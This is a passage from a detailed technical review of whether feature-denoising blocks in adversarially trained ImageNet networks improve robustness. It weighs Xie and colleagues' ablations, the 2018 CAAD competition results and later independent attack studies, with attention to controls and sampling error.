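The four denoising blocks add weights and layers as well as filters, and the extra weights or layers alone could improve accuracy. Xie and colleagues therefore trained two more ResNet-152s as controls. One had four null blocks, which are denoising blocks without the filter. The other had four extra bottleneck blocks, the ordinary residual blocks of a ResNet-152. Each bottleneck block has three convolutions, so the second control is in effect a ResNet-164.

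The two controls are close in size. On a feature map with C channels, a null block has C² weights in its convolution. A bottleneck block reduces the channels to a quarter, applies a 3×3 convolution and restores the original number, which takes

$$\frac{C^2}{4} + 9\left(\frac{C}{4}\right)^2 + \frac{C^2}{4} = 1.0625\,C^2$$

weights. The bottleneck block also has something that the null block lacks, since its 3×3 convolution can combine neighbouring positions. A learned convolution could in principle act as a local smoothing filter, so it is a demanding control for the mean filter in particular.

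Xie and colleagues tested six versions of the denoising block: a mean filter, a median filter, two bilateral filters and two non-local filters. Under attacks of 10 to 100 steps, all six beat the plain network and both controls, the null blocks and the bottleneck blocks. The Gaussian non-local version did best, only marginally ahead of the dot-product non-local version.

The null block does not control for the extra weights in the Gaussian version's embeddings. However, the dot-product version does nearly as well without those weights, so they explain little of the difference between the non-local filters and the null block.

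The type of filter matters less than one might expect. The other five versions all fall between the plain network and the Gaussian non-local one, which differ by 3.2 points at ten attack steps and 3.8 points at a hundred. Even the mean filter, which blurs everything equally, helps. Xie and colleagues call this somewhat surprising and take the common gain as evidence that feature denoising is a sound design principle. The gain would also fit the less specific explanation that the network benefits from any fixed operation that pools information across positions.

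The filters account for only part of the headline gain, because adding four bottleneck blocks also improved on the plain ResNet-152. The best filter's lead over that control must therefore be less than 3.2 points at ten attack steps and less than 3.8 at a hundred. Xie and colleagues did not test the controls or the simpler filters at 2000 steps. The ranking seems unlikely to reverse by then, because the two networks they did test at 2000 steps, one with denoising blocks and one without, each lost less than three points between 100 and 2000 steps.

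They also took the best block apart:

| Network | PGD-10 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 52.5 | 41.7 |
| Four Gaussian non-local blocks | 55.7 | 45.5 |
| The same without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| The same without the skip connection | training failed | training failed |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the network is less accurate than one with no blocks, by 0.4 points under a 10-step attack and 4.9 points under a 100-step attack. The block keeps its filter and skip connection, but it adds the smoothed features to the originals without first remixing their channels. Smoothing features evidently doesn't help unless the network can learn how to use the result, and Xie and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

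The convolution can't account for the whole gain either, because the null block has the same convolution and does worse than every version with a filter. The gain depends on having both the convolution and a filter. Without the skip connection, the loss did not fall during training, so it is unknown how robust a network would be if all its features had to pass through the filters.

More denoising blocks did not clearly help against white-box attacks. The entry that won the 2018 competition, a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block, reached 56.0% accuracy under PGD-10 and 40.4% under PGD-100, where it was less accurate than the plain ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues caution that they trained the entry with slightly different settings, so the number of blocks may not explain the lower accuracy. They also built a ResNet-152 with a denoising block after every residual block,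 which would have made a cleaner comparison, but they report only its accuracy under black-box attacks.

### Training without attacks

The same blocks made almost no difference when Xie and colleagues trained the networks on clean images. The plain ResNet-152 classified 78.91% of clean validation images correctly, and two repeat runs scored 0.05 points higher and 0.04 points lower. The other networks differed from the first run as follows:

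| Added to ResNet-152 | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Four bottleneck blocks | +0.13 |
| Four null blocks | +0.15 |
| Four blocks, mean filter | +0.01 |
| Four blocks, median filter | −0.12 |
| Four blocks, bilateral filter (Gaussian) | +0.15 |
| Four blocks, non-local means (Gaussian) | +0.17 |

Without adversarial training, the null blocks came within 0.02 points of the best filters in accuracy on clean images, but after adversarial training the Gaussian non-local blocks raised that accuracy by 2.98 points. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 16.6 points in the plain network and by 13.8 points in the network with blocks.

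Xie and colleagues infer that the blocks may have a special advantage when a network has to withstand attacks, as one would expect if they remove noise that only adversarial images produce. A simpler explanation is that ResNet-152 may already have nearly all the capacity it needs for clean images but too little for adversarial ones, so almost any useful addition would help mainly in adversarial training. Two results point to this explanation. Non-local blocks improved a smaller network, ResNet-50, by 0.7 points with clean training, and Xie and Yuille found that making the network deeper than ResNet-152 helped much more in adversarial training than in clean training.

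### Chance and the choice of attack

The 3.4-point gap between the two main networks under PGD-2000 is too large to come from the choice of test images. An accuracy near 40% measured on 50,000 images has a standard error of about 0.22 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 0.31 points, and probably less here because both networks were tested on the same images. The gap is about eleven times the 0.31-point figure.

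This calculation treats the two trained networks as fixed. Retraining the same architecture with different random starting weights and a different order of images gives a somewhat different network, and testing on 50,000 images doesn't average out that variation. The three runs with clean training differed by only 0.09 points, but adversarial training may vary more. Later results from Xie and Yuille give a rough idea of how much. They trained plain ResNet-152s with five batch sizes from 512 to 8192, using a slightly modified recipe, and accuracy under PGD-2000 ranged from 41.9% to 43.3%. Some of that 1.4-point range is presumably a real effect of batch size. Even if all of it were chance, the 3.4-point difference would still be large, though no longer overwhelming.

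Their plain ResNet-152 is probably the same trained network as the 2018 one, since its accuracy matches the 2018 figures to one decimal place on clean images and at 10, 20, 100 and 2000 attack steps. It therefore does not serve as an independent replication.

The ablations partly substitute for repeated runs, because each version of the block required a separate run. Eight networks had four added blocks, six with filters and two without. The two without filters scored lowest, which would happen by chance only once in 28 times if the filters made no difference. This is reasonable evidence that filters help, but not of how much. Xie and colleagues chose the Gaussian version as their main result because it had scored best on the validation images. Choosing this way tends to favour a lucky run, but the dot-product version came a close second, which suggests that any inflation is small.

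A bigger limitation is that the test attack closely resembles the training attack. Both are random-target PGD at ε = 16 with a step size of 1 (except in the ten-step test), and they differ mainly in the number of steps. A network could learn to resist this attack without resisting others equally well. Xie and colleagues also tried a one-step attack, its iterative version and a variant with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, but PGD was stronger than all three. The one-step attack's weakness relative to PGD is mild evidence against gradient masking, because Athalye and colleagues list the reverse as a warning sign.

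The denoising blocks are differentiable, which is a further argument against gradient masking. Several earlier defences cleaned up the image itself with operations that have no useful gradient, and attackers got around them by approximating the gradient. PGD can work through the denoising blocks directly, and the gain persisted when it did. This rules out the crudest form of masking, but not a loss surface that is merely harder for PGD to follow. The levelling-off near 2000 steps does not settle the question, because PGD with a fixed step size can stall. Xie and colleagues report no white-box results for other values of ε or for random restarts.

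Above all, they report no accuracy under untargeted attack for any of these networks. The plain ResNet-152 was only 6.3% accurate under Qin and colleagues' untargeted attack, and a 3.4-point lead in the milder test might not hold under an attack that strong.

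## What does the win in the 2018 competition show?

Xie and colleagues measured the white-box gains on their own networks, but outsiders scored the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD). An entry built on denoising blocks won the defence track with 50.6% accuracy, against 40.8% for the runner-up. That lead is about three times the gain from the blocks under white-box attack. However, it does not show how much the blocks contributed, because the two entries may have differed in nearly everything and nobody entered the winning network without its blocks.

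### The online contest and the live one

According to GeekPwn (2018), the hacking contest that hosted CAAD, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, launched the competition. Google Brain had run a similar competition in 2017 at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes that earlier competition and several of its best entries.

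The 2018 competition took place online and had three tracks. In the untargeted and targeted attack tracks, teams submitted programs that altered images to fool unknown classifiers. Teams in the defence track submitted classifiers that had to label the altered images correctly. According to an article sponsored by the organisers (TechNode, 2018), registration ran from 10 May to 31 August, and teams could enter more than one track. Nearly a hundred teams took part, and the defence track drew more than 20 entries.

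GeekPwn also held a live contest, the CAAD CTF, in which a handful of teams attacked each other's systems on stage. TSAIL, a group from Tsinghua University, won a round in Las Vegas in August, according to a machine-translated article on Alibaba Cloud. Xie and Wu, two of the block's inventors, won the round in Shanghai in October. GeekPwn attributes their victory to an attack that made Amazon's celebrity-recognition service identify the host as Arnold Schwarzenegger. This win is therefore little evidence about denoising blocks. The 50.6% figure comes only from the online competition.

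### Rules and scoring

In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018) describe how the rules changed from one year to the next. Their team won both attack tracks in 2018 and came third in defence.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 4 to 16, fixed only at test time | 32, known in advance |
| Time limit | 100 images in 500 seconds | 1000 images in 1000 seconds |
| Graphics processor | Nvidia K80 | Nvidia P100 |
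| Defence score | Based on accuracy against all attacks | All-or-nothing |

The 2018 competition let attackers change each pixel value by up to 32, twice the limit of 16 that Xie and colleagues had used in training. Even changes of 16 can be plainly visible.

The winner's 50.6% accuracy is not comparable with accuracies measured on ImageNet itself, because the contest used its own secret test images. For the 2017 contest, the organisers collected pictures that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with pretrained ImageNet classifiers and checked the labels by hand. The 2018 contest kept this format. Pictures chosen this way are probably easier than ordinary ImageNet photographs, because a classifier has already recognised them. An ordinary Inception-v3 misclassified only 3.1% of the 1000 images that teams received for development, whereas the ResNet-152 that Xie and colleagues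 trained on clean images misclassified about 21% of the ImageNet validation set.

Under the all-or-nothing criterion, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every attacker's version of it right. There were 48 attackers in 2018, so a classifier's score depends heavily on whether the attacks fool it on the same images. If each attack fooled it on 5% of images, its score would be about 8.5% (0.95<sup>48</sup>) if the errors were independent and 95% if they all fell on the same images. The score cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy against the most effective attack.

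### The guided denoiser that won in 2017

The winner of the 2017 defence track also removed noise, but from the image instead of the feature maps. Liao, Liang and colleagues describe it in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). An ordinary denoiser learns to reproduce the clean pixels, but the small errors it leaves grow as they pass through the classifier. The guided denoiser instead learned to make the classifier's output for the cleaned-up adversarial image match its output for the original.

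The team trained one denoiser for each of four pretrained classifiers, using images from 14 kinds of attack at ε = 16, and averaged the four sets of logits. This entry finished first among 107 teams against 91 non-targeted and 65 targeted attacks.

The guided denoiser did far worse when Xie and colleagues tested it under the 2018 rules. They ran the five best attackers from 2017 on the ImageNet validation set at ε = 32, and its all-or-nothing accuracy was 0.04%, or about 20 images in 50,000. Without the two most effective attackers, accuracy was 13.4%. Part of the drop must come from the larger ε, since the denoisers were trained at ε = 16. But the defence was also much weaker against some attacks than others. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the attack that had won in 2017 fooled it on 69.9% of images, and their own attack fooled it on all of them. The all-or-nothing criterion exposes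 this kind of weakness, which a score based on accuracy against many attacks can hide.

The guided denoiser took first place in the 2017 contest but had no robustness to white-box attackers, who can compute gradients through the defense. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used existing techniques to reduce its ImageNet accuracy to 0% at ε = 4. The 2018 contest was also a black-box test, so winning it does not by itself show white-box robustness.

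### The 2018 ranking

The winning entry was a ResNeXt-101 with a denoising block after every residual block and 32 parallel groups in its convolutions. It classified each image once, using one network and one crop, so its score did not come from averaging. Many defences average predictions over several networks or several versions of the image, which usually helps.

Every entry outside the top two scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%. For the third-placed defence, Sharma and colleagues added random noise to the image, kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value (which leaves four possible levels) and passed the result to five publicly available adversarially trained networks. They had noticed that their own attack made most classifiers answer "jigsaw puzzle", so they made their defence use its second choice whenever "jigsaw puzzle" was its first. On the development images,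 the defence kept 44.2% accuracy against the 2017 winning attack and 42.0% against their own. In the contest, where it faced 48 attackers at once, it scored below 10%.

Sharma and colleagues considered adversarial training on ImageNet computationally impractical, so they wrote that defenders had to find other ways to protect existing classifiers. Xie and colleagues had enough hardware to train this way, which may have put them well ahead of most other entrants even without denoising blocks.

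TSAIL came second with 40.8%. Three people involved in its entry (Yinpeng Dong, Tianyu Pang and their instructor Jun Zhu) had also worked on the guided denoiser, but it is unclear what they submitted in 2018. GeekPwn's announcement lists the team's members but not its method, and Xie and colleagues give only its score. The article on Alibaba Cloud describes two training losses that the group had proposed as defences, one to make adversarial images easier to detect and one to keep the classes far apart in the network's last layer, but it does not link either to the online entry. The 9.8-point gap between first and second place therefore cannot be traced to any particular difference in design.

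The win is still good evidence for the system as a whole, because the system's makers could not tune it to the test images or the 48 attacks the way researchers can when they test their own defence.

### How the attackers worked

The usual approach was to build perturbations on publicly available networks, most of them standard classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues won the non-targeted track with a generator, a network that learns in advance to turn clean images into adversarial ones. Theirs had learned to fool a set of pretrained classifiers at ε = 16, and they doubled its perturbations to reach 32. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, trained similar generators against ten pretrained networks. Eight of these networks had only ordinary training, and the other two had trained on adversarial images from other networks. Dong and colleagues claim second and third place in the non-targeted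 track, but GeekPwn lists different teams in those places.

Generators suited the time limit because their slow optimization happens before the contest, and they then need only one pass per image. Iterative attacks had about a second per image, so the method that won in 2017 had to drop from ten steps to seven. The limit also ruled out some much stronger attacks. In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues resized and padded the image at random before each step of a targeted attack. Its success rate against NASNet, a network they had not used to build the images, was 0.9% after 10 steps and 71.5% after 1000. They could not submit the 1000-step version, so the winning defense was not tested against it.

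Such attacks are most dangerous to defences that reuse public networks, because the attacker has often used the same networks to develop the attack. Sharma and colleagues included all five of the released adversarially trained networks in their targeted attack, and their own defence relied on those five. The winning network was new, and no attacker had a copy of it.

The winning entry had also been adversarially trained with PGD, which by itself makes a network hard to fool with images built on other networks. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) reports that, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, PGD images built on a group of other networks fooled four ordinarily trained networks 50% to 82% of the time, but an adversarially trained one only 13.9% of the time. ImageNet at ε = 32 is a very different setting, but the same effect would help any adversarially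 trained entry.

### The winner under white-box attack

Under a white-box PGD-100 attack at ε = 16, the winner was less accurate, despite its rank, than the ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks and even the plain ResNet-152.

*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* tests the released versions of these three networks and finds the same order. Besides PGD, it uses a new attack that accumulates momentum and produces a sequence of adversarial images instead of one. The last two columns of the table show how often each 100-step attack made the network predict the attacker's chosen class, so lower figures are better for the defence.

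| Network | Accuracy under PGD-100 (%) | PGD success (%) | New attack's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-152 | 41.7 | 31.0 | 35.1 |
| ResNet-152, four blocks | 45.5 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, winning entry | 40.4 | 31.6 | 36.4 |

The winning network was thus about as vulnerable to white-box attacks as a plain ResNet-152. The two networks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show that the extra blocks are responsible, but a network can evidently win a contest based on transfer attacks without being especially robust to white-box attacks.

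### Dividing the credit

Separating the effect of the blocks from that of adversarial training would require a second entry that was identical except for the blocks. The contest had none, but Xie and colleagues made this kind of comparison with their ResNet-152s. They used the same test that the guided denoiser had failed, with the five best attackers from 2017, ε = 32 and the all-or-nothing criterion.

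| Network | Accuracy (%) | Difference from plain ResNet-152 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 winner | 0.04 | −43.1 |
| Plain ResNet-152 | 43.1 | – |
| Four null blocks | 44.1 | +1.0 |
| Four blocks, local filters (mean, median, bilateral) | 43.6 to 44.4 | +0.5 to +1.3 |
| Four blocks, non-local means (dot product) | 46.2 | +3.1 |
| Four blocks, non-local means (Gaussian) | 46.4 | +3.3 |
| A block after every residual block (Gaussian) | 49.5 | +6.4 |

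An adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks accounts for nearly nine tenths of the improvement in score from the 2017 winner to the best network. Xie and colleagues themselves conclude from its score that a successful implementation of adversarial training is critical. The comparison somewhat favors their baseline, because the 2017 attackers had targeted the kind of public network that the 2017 winner, the guided denoiser, relied on.

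Four non-local blocks add about three points of accuracy, much as they did under white-box attack. The null blocks account for one of these points, which leaves about two for the filter. The dot-product version scores 2.1 points higher than the null block, with no more parameters. The Gaussian version came from a separate training run and scored almost the same as the dot-product version, so the gain is probably not due to a lucky run.

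The local filters did no better than the null block in this test, although they had beaten it under white-box attack. Xie and colleagues conclude that non-local denoising matters more than local denoising against these attackers. Removing noise from feature maps is apparently not enough, since the median and bilateral filters did not help here.

Most of the three-point gain could reflect better recognition of unperturbed images rather than resistance to attacks. The Gaussian blocks also raised clean accuracy by three points, and a network that misclassifies an unperturbed image will rarely classify it correctly against all five attackers. Accuracy in the black-box test was 69% of clean accuracy for the plain network and 71% for the network with blocks, so by this measure the blocks made the network slightly more resistant to transferred attacks.

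Putting a denoising block after every residual block added another 3.1 points. This arrangement is closest to the winning entry but has the weakest control, because Xie and colleagues report no network with fifty null blocks. Fifty Gaussian blocks add nearly ten times as many weights as four, so the extra gain could come from the filters, the added weights or the added depth.

Plain adversarial training on this scale might well have won the competition without the blocks. In the controlled test, the plain ResNet-152 was 6.4 points less accurate than the version with blocks everywhere. Subtracting 6.4 points from the winner's 50.6% leaves about 44%, still above TSAIL's 40.8%. This is a rough guess, because it assumes that the blocks add as much accuracy to a ResNeXt-101 as to a ResNet-152, against 48 attackers as against five, and on the secret images as on ImageNet. An error of a few points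 would be enough to put TSAIL ahead.

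## What did independent tests on ImageNet find?

The 2018 contest could not separate the effect of the blocks from that of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues came closer by training a ResNet-152 with and without the blocks. At ε = 4, the network with the blocks kept 38.9% accuracy under a strong untargeted attack, and the one without them kept 39.7%. They also attacked two ResNet-152s that Xie and colleagues had trained at ε = 16 and released. In that test, the network with the blocks kept 7.5% accuracy and the one without them kept 6.3%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

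### The retrained pair at ε = 4

Qin and colleagues were comparing their own training method with two baselines, so they had a reason to favour their method but no reason to favour one baseline over the other. All their ImageNet figures come from the first 1000 validation images. The table gives percentages, and lower figures in the last column are better for the defence.

| ResNet-152 | ε | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Success, random-target attack |
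|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, retrained | 4 | 69.2 | 39.7 | 0.5 |
| With blocks, retrained | 4 | 69.7 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 4 | 72.7 | 47.0 | 0.4 |
| Plain, released | 16 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 40.0 |
| With blocks, released | 16 | 66.8 | 7.5 | 38.0 |
| Qin and colleagues' method | 16 | 51.2 | 6.1 | 43.8 |

At ε = 4, the blocks raised clean accuracy by half a point, compared with three points in the 2018 networks, and lowered accuracy under attack by 0.8 points. The random-target column is uninformative at this limit because it compares five images with four.

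The third row shows that the same architecture could do much better. The method behind it, local linearity regularization, starts from the observation that the loss of a robust network is nearly linear close to each image. It measures the largest error of a linear prediction within the limit:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \big|$$

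Training then minimizes the ordinary loss on clean images plus two penalties, one on γ and one on the change in loss that the gradient predicts for the same δ. If both are small, no permitted perturbation can raise the loss by much. Two gradient steps were enough to find δ, compared with 30 in the adversarial training of the baselines. Training took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores, compared with 36 hours for adversarial training. Without any denoising blocks, the model's robust accuracy was 7.3 points higher than the plain baseline's, and its clean accuracy was 3.5 points higher. At ε = 16 the method had no such advantage and lost a lot of clean accuracy.

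The reliability of the comparison between the two baselines depends on how closely their training recipes match. Both used 30 PGD steps and were tested with the same attack. But Qin and colleagues describe their ImageNet schedule in detail only for their own method, so it is reasonable to assume that the two baselines shared a schedule, but the paper doesn't confirm it. They also don't specify which of the filters their denoising blocks used.

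It is also unclear which activation function the retrained ImageNet baselines used. For their ImageNet ResNet-152, they chose softplus, log(1 + e<sup>x</sup>), a smooth version of the usual ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, because their method assumes a smooth loss. Their CIFAR-10 results label each retrained network as softplus or ReLU, but their ImageNet results do not. The retrained baselines probably used softplus too. If so, the pair differs from the 2018 networks in activation function as well as in ε. That would not bias the comparison within the pair, but the blocks might help more in a network with ReLU.

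The attack ran 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points, and the model failed on an image if any of the 20 runs succeeded. Each step used Adam, an optimizer that scales steps by running averages of past gradients, instead of the gradient's sign. Qin and colleagues consistently found Adam stronger. They cut the step size tenfold after 100 steps and again after 150, and report that this helps most where the gradient is misleading. The loss was the gap between the highest wrong logit at each step and the true class's logit, which avoided the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy.

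### How much can 1000 images show?

An accuracy of p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For accuracies near 39% and n = 1000, this is about 1.5 percentage points. The difference between two such accuracies, treated as independent, has a standard error of about 2.2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 4.3. The observed difference of −0.8 points is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 3.5, so the test can't rule out a gain of three points.

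A three-point gain seems hard to reconcile with this result, though. If the true gain were three points, a sample of 1000 images would show a difference of −0.8 points or worse only about once in 24 tries.

Both networks were also tested on the same images, which probably makes the true margin narrower. The standard error of the difference is about √(d/1000), where d is the share of images that one network got right and the other got wrong. If the networks' errors were independent, d would be about 48% at these accuracies, which gives the margin of 4.3 points. If d were only 20%, the margin would be 2.8 points, and the largest plausible gain would be 2.0. The interval excludes a three-point gain if d is below about 38%, which seems likely for two networks of nearly the same design. Qin and colleagues report only totals, so d is unknown.

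Pulling the other way is the variation between training runs, since Qin and colleagues report only one run of each network.

Using all 50,000 validation images would at least have reduced the sampling error, bringing the unpaired margin down to about 0.6 points. At 4000 attack steps per image, that would have taken some 200 million forward and backward passes, or about a twentieth of the computation needed to train one such network adversarially for 110 epochs. Qin and colleagues cite limited computing resources as the reason for their smaller sample. It was large enough for their own purposes, since their method's lead of 7.3 points is well outside that sample's margin of error.

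Sampling error aside, the 3.4-point gain reported in 2018 was measured at ε = 16, and the blocks could in principle help only against large perturbations. The released networks were trained at ε = 16, so they are the ones to test for this effect.

### From 42.6% to 7.5%

For the released ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks, Xie and colleagues report a score of 42.6% at ε = 16, while Qin and colleagues report 7.5%. Both can be right because the attacker in the first test had to make the model predict one randomly chosen class, while any wrong class counted in the second.

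The random-target results help estimate how much of the fall in accuracy comes from letting the attacker choose the class and how much from a better optimizer. Qin and colleagues' random-target attack produced the chosen class on 38.0% of images. In *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, 100-step PGD succeeded on 27.7% of images against the same network, leaving 45.5% accuracy. The stronger optimizer and the restarts therefore raised the success rate by about ten points. Even if the network had previously classified every one of those extra images correctly, accuracy would have fallen only to about 35%, and it could have stayed in the forties. Most of the remaining drop, some 28 points, must come from letting the attacker choose the class. This split is rough because the two tests used different samples of images.

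Qin and colleagues attacked the released networks with and without the blocks, and the network with blocks did slightly better under both attacks. The attack with random targets succeeded two percentage points less often against it. Under the untargeted attack, it classified 75 images correctly, compared with 63 for the plain network. That is a gain of 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −1.0 to 3.4. Some of this gain would be expected from better recognition alone, because the network with blocks also classified 27 more of the clean images correctly. Of the images each network classified correctly when clean, the network with blocks still classified 11.2% correctly under the untargeted attack, and the plain network 9.8%.

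When almost nothing survives, differences between defences mean little in practice. Qin and colleagues themselves treat everything below 8% as very poor.

### An attack that tries the classes one by one

Even that small lead may depend on the attack. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) tested the same two released networks at ε = 16. The network with blocks did better under a regular PGD attack, but the two were "on par" under MultiTargeted, a stronger untargeted attack that used the same amount of computation.

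A regular untargeted attack raises the logit of whichever wrong class is currently closest to overtaking the true one, and it can fail when that class cannot win within the perturbation limit. Suppose a photograph of a dog could be misclassified as a wolf or a fox. From many starting points, wolf is the closest competitor, so the attack raises the wolf logit, but no change within the limit makes it exceed the dog logit. A change in the opposite direction would make the fox logit exceed it, but the attack misses this. MultiTargeted avoids the problem by fixing one wrong class per run, maximizing that class's logit minus the true class's, and then moving on to the next class. In the paper's one-dimensional example of this kind, two runs of the regular attack succeed 75% of the time, while two runs of MultiTargeted always succeed.

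The regular attack is most likely to miss an adversarial input when few wrong classes are reachable. The paper reports a test of this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Two runs of the attack always found an adversarial input when both wrong classes were reachable, but found one only 92.4% of the time when a single wrong class was. Real networks are not linear, but adversarially trained ones are fairly close to linear around each image.

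This may explain why networks with blocks do better under regular PGD. The random-target results suggest that a network with blocks has fewer wrong classes within reach of a typical image. If so, a regular attack will miss more of the adversarial images that exist for that network, and will overstate its robustness more than the plain network's. MultiTargeted finds an adversarial image even when only one wrong class is within reach. On this account, the blocks make it harder to push an image towards an arbitrary class, as the 2018 tests showed, but do little about the easiest class, which is the one that matters to an untargeted attacker. The paper adds that its result need not conflict with that of Xie and colleagues, since the two concern different attacks.

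On ImageNet, the attack targeted only the classes with the highest scores on the clean image, with 20 starting points and 200 steps for each. Targeting just the top two was enough to beat the regular attack on every network tested. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them, so there is no exact figure for "on par".

The finding is also only partly independent of Qin and colleagues' result. The test used the same 1000 images, the first in the validation set, and its code comes from DeepMind, where most of them worked. If the blocks happen to do unusually badly on those images, both tests would make them look worse than they are.

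### The released networks side by side

A test from outside that laboratory, on other images, gave similar results. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, compared ten-step untargeted attacks at ε = 16 on the 1000 development images from the 2017 competition. Their own attack takes larger steps than usual. When the accumulated change to a pixel exceeds ε, it passes the excess to neighbouring pixels instead of discarding it, so the perturbation clusters in patches.

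The networks Gao and colleagues attacked included the released plain ResNet-152, the version with four denoising blocks, and the ResNeXt-101 that won the 2018 competition. The table shows some of their success rates in percent. They had already subtracted each network's error rate on clean images from these figures.

| Attacker built the images on | Attack | Plain ResNet-152 | ResNet-152, four blocks | ResNeXt-101, winning entry |
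|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | One-step | 71.3 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| The target itself | Iterative with momentum | 81.5 | 78.5 | 79.0 |
| The target itself | Iterative | 83.7 | 82.5 | 81.6 |
| The target itself | Patch-wise | 88.1 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| The ResNeXt-101 | Iterative | 55.1 | 55.9 | – |
| The ResNeXt-101 | Patch-wise | 62.0 | 60.8 | – |
| Four ordinary networks | Iterative | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
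| Four ordinary networks | Patch-wise, strongest variant | 10.6 | 10.4 | 11.7 |

Gao and colleagues ran nine white-box attacks, and the network with blocks did better than the plain one against all of them, by 2.8 points on average. This is the best third-party evidence in the blocks' favour, but it is weaker than nine wins suggest because all nine attacks used the same images and the same two networks. The lead was also smaller against the strongest attacks, which matter most. It was three to four and a half points against several of the weaker attacks, but only 1.2 and 1.5 against the two strongest, well within the sampling error for 1000 images.

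These figures also confirm that little accuracy remains after an untargeted attack at this limit. A ten-step attack lowered one network's accuracy by 86.6 percentage points, leaving at most 13.4%, even though the pictures were easier to classify than ordinary ImageNet photographs.

The lead disappears when the adversarial images come from another network. Across the nine attacks built on the ResNeXt-101, the average success rate was 49.7% against the plain ResNet-152 and 49.9% against the one with blocks. This test may slightly disadvantage the ResNet-152 with blocks, since the ResNeXt-101 has them too and its adversarial images might work better against a similar network. The success rates also subtract errors on clean images, which hides any advantage in clean accuracy.

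Attacks built on ordinary networks rarely fooled any of the three. The strongest patch-wise variant fooled the plain ResNet-152 on 10.6% of images and the network with denoising blocks on 10.4%. The same attack succeeded on 83% to 89% of images against three older defences, which had trained on adversarial images from other networks. The 2018 competition rewarded resistance to this kind of transfer, which here comes almost entirely from PGD training. The winning entry, with a denoising block after every residual block, was slightly easier to fool than the plain ResNet-152.

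### Tests without a plain counterpart

Many other studies attacked a released network with denoising blocks but did not attack a matching network without them. Their results show how robust that network is, but not how much the blocks contribute to its robustness.

The broadest test is *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), in which Dong, Fu and colleagues evaluated eight ImageNet models on 1000 randomly chosen validation images. Three of the paper's authors had been involved in the runner-up entry in 2018. The released ResNet-152 with denoising blocks did best under untargeted white-box attacks, and its clean accuracy on the sample was 64.3%.

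The model with denoising blocks led the eight ImageNet models that Dong, Fu and colleagues compared, but its competition was weak. The other seven were an ordinary Inception-v3, a network trained on other networks' adversarial images, an adversarial logit pairing model, and four defences that compress, coarsen or randomize the image. The model with blocks was the only one trained with plain PGD adversarial training, and Dong, Fu and colleagues credit its lead to that training rather than to the filters. It was also the only ResNet-152. According to their appendix, six of the others used an Inception-v3 and one used a ResNet-50. Their white-box iterative attacks ran for 20 steps, a tenth as many as each run of Qin and colleagues' attack.

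Under black-box attacks that query the network repeatedly, the two randomized defences usually scored higher than the model with blocks. Dong, Fu and colleagues attribute this to the defences' random answers, which mislead the attacker's search. They mainly warn that the ranking of two defences can reverse as ε or the number of attack steps changes. On CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network was more accurate than another at ε of about 13 but less accurate at about 38. They therefore recommend plotting accuracy over a range of ε. The untargeted results for ResNet-152 with and without blocks cover only two values of ε, and each comes from a different pair of networks.

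*Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) tested a better way of choosing starting points on the released network with blocks. Random points near an image tend to produce almost the same logits, so 20 restarts may add little to a single run. The paper's method first takes two steps that push the logits in a random direction, then starts the attack from there. It reduced accuracy to 42.3%, compared with 43.5% for ordinary restarts. The ε must have been much smaller than 16, because Gao and colleagues' ten-step attack at that limit left very little accuracy. The 1.2-point drop is modest and close to the 1.6 points that Tashiro and colleagues found for a plain adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, so badly chosen starting points had not inflated the measured accuracy of the network with blocks by an unusual amount.

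Several transfer studies treat the released networks as hard targets. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) found its attack less effective against the ResNet-152 with blocks, and suggests that ε = 16 may be too small a limit for attacking a network trained at ε = 16. That explanation would also apply to the plain network, which the study did not include. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019) used the ResNet-152 with blocks to build attacks against the ResNeXt-101, which it calls the most robust of the released models. The white-box results in the 2018 paper do not support that description.

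The names these studies use can also mislead. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) calls all three released networks "denoise models", and Gao and colleagues call them feature-denoising defences. One of the three is the plain ResNet-152, which has no denoising blocks, so an average over all three does not measure the effect of the blocks.

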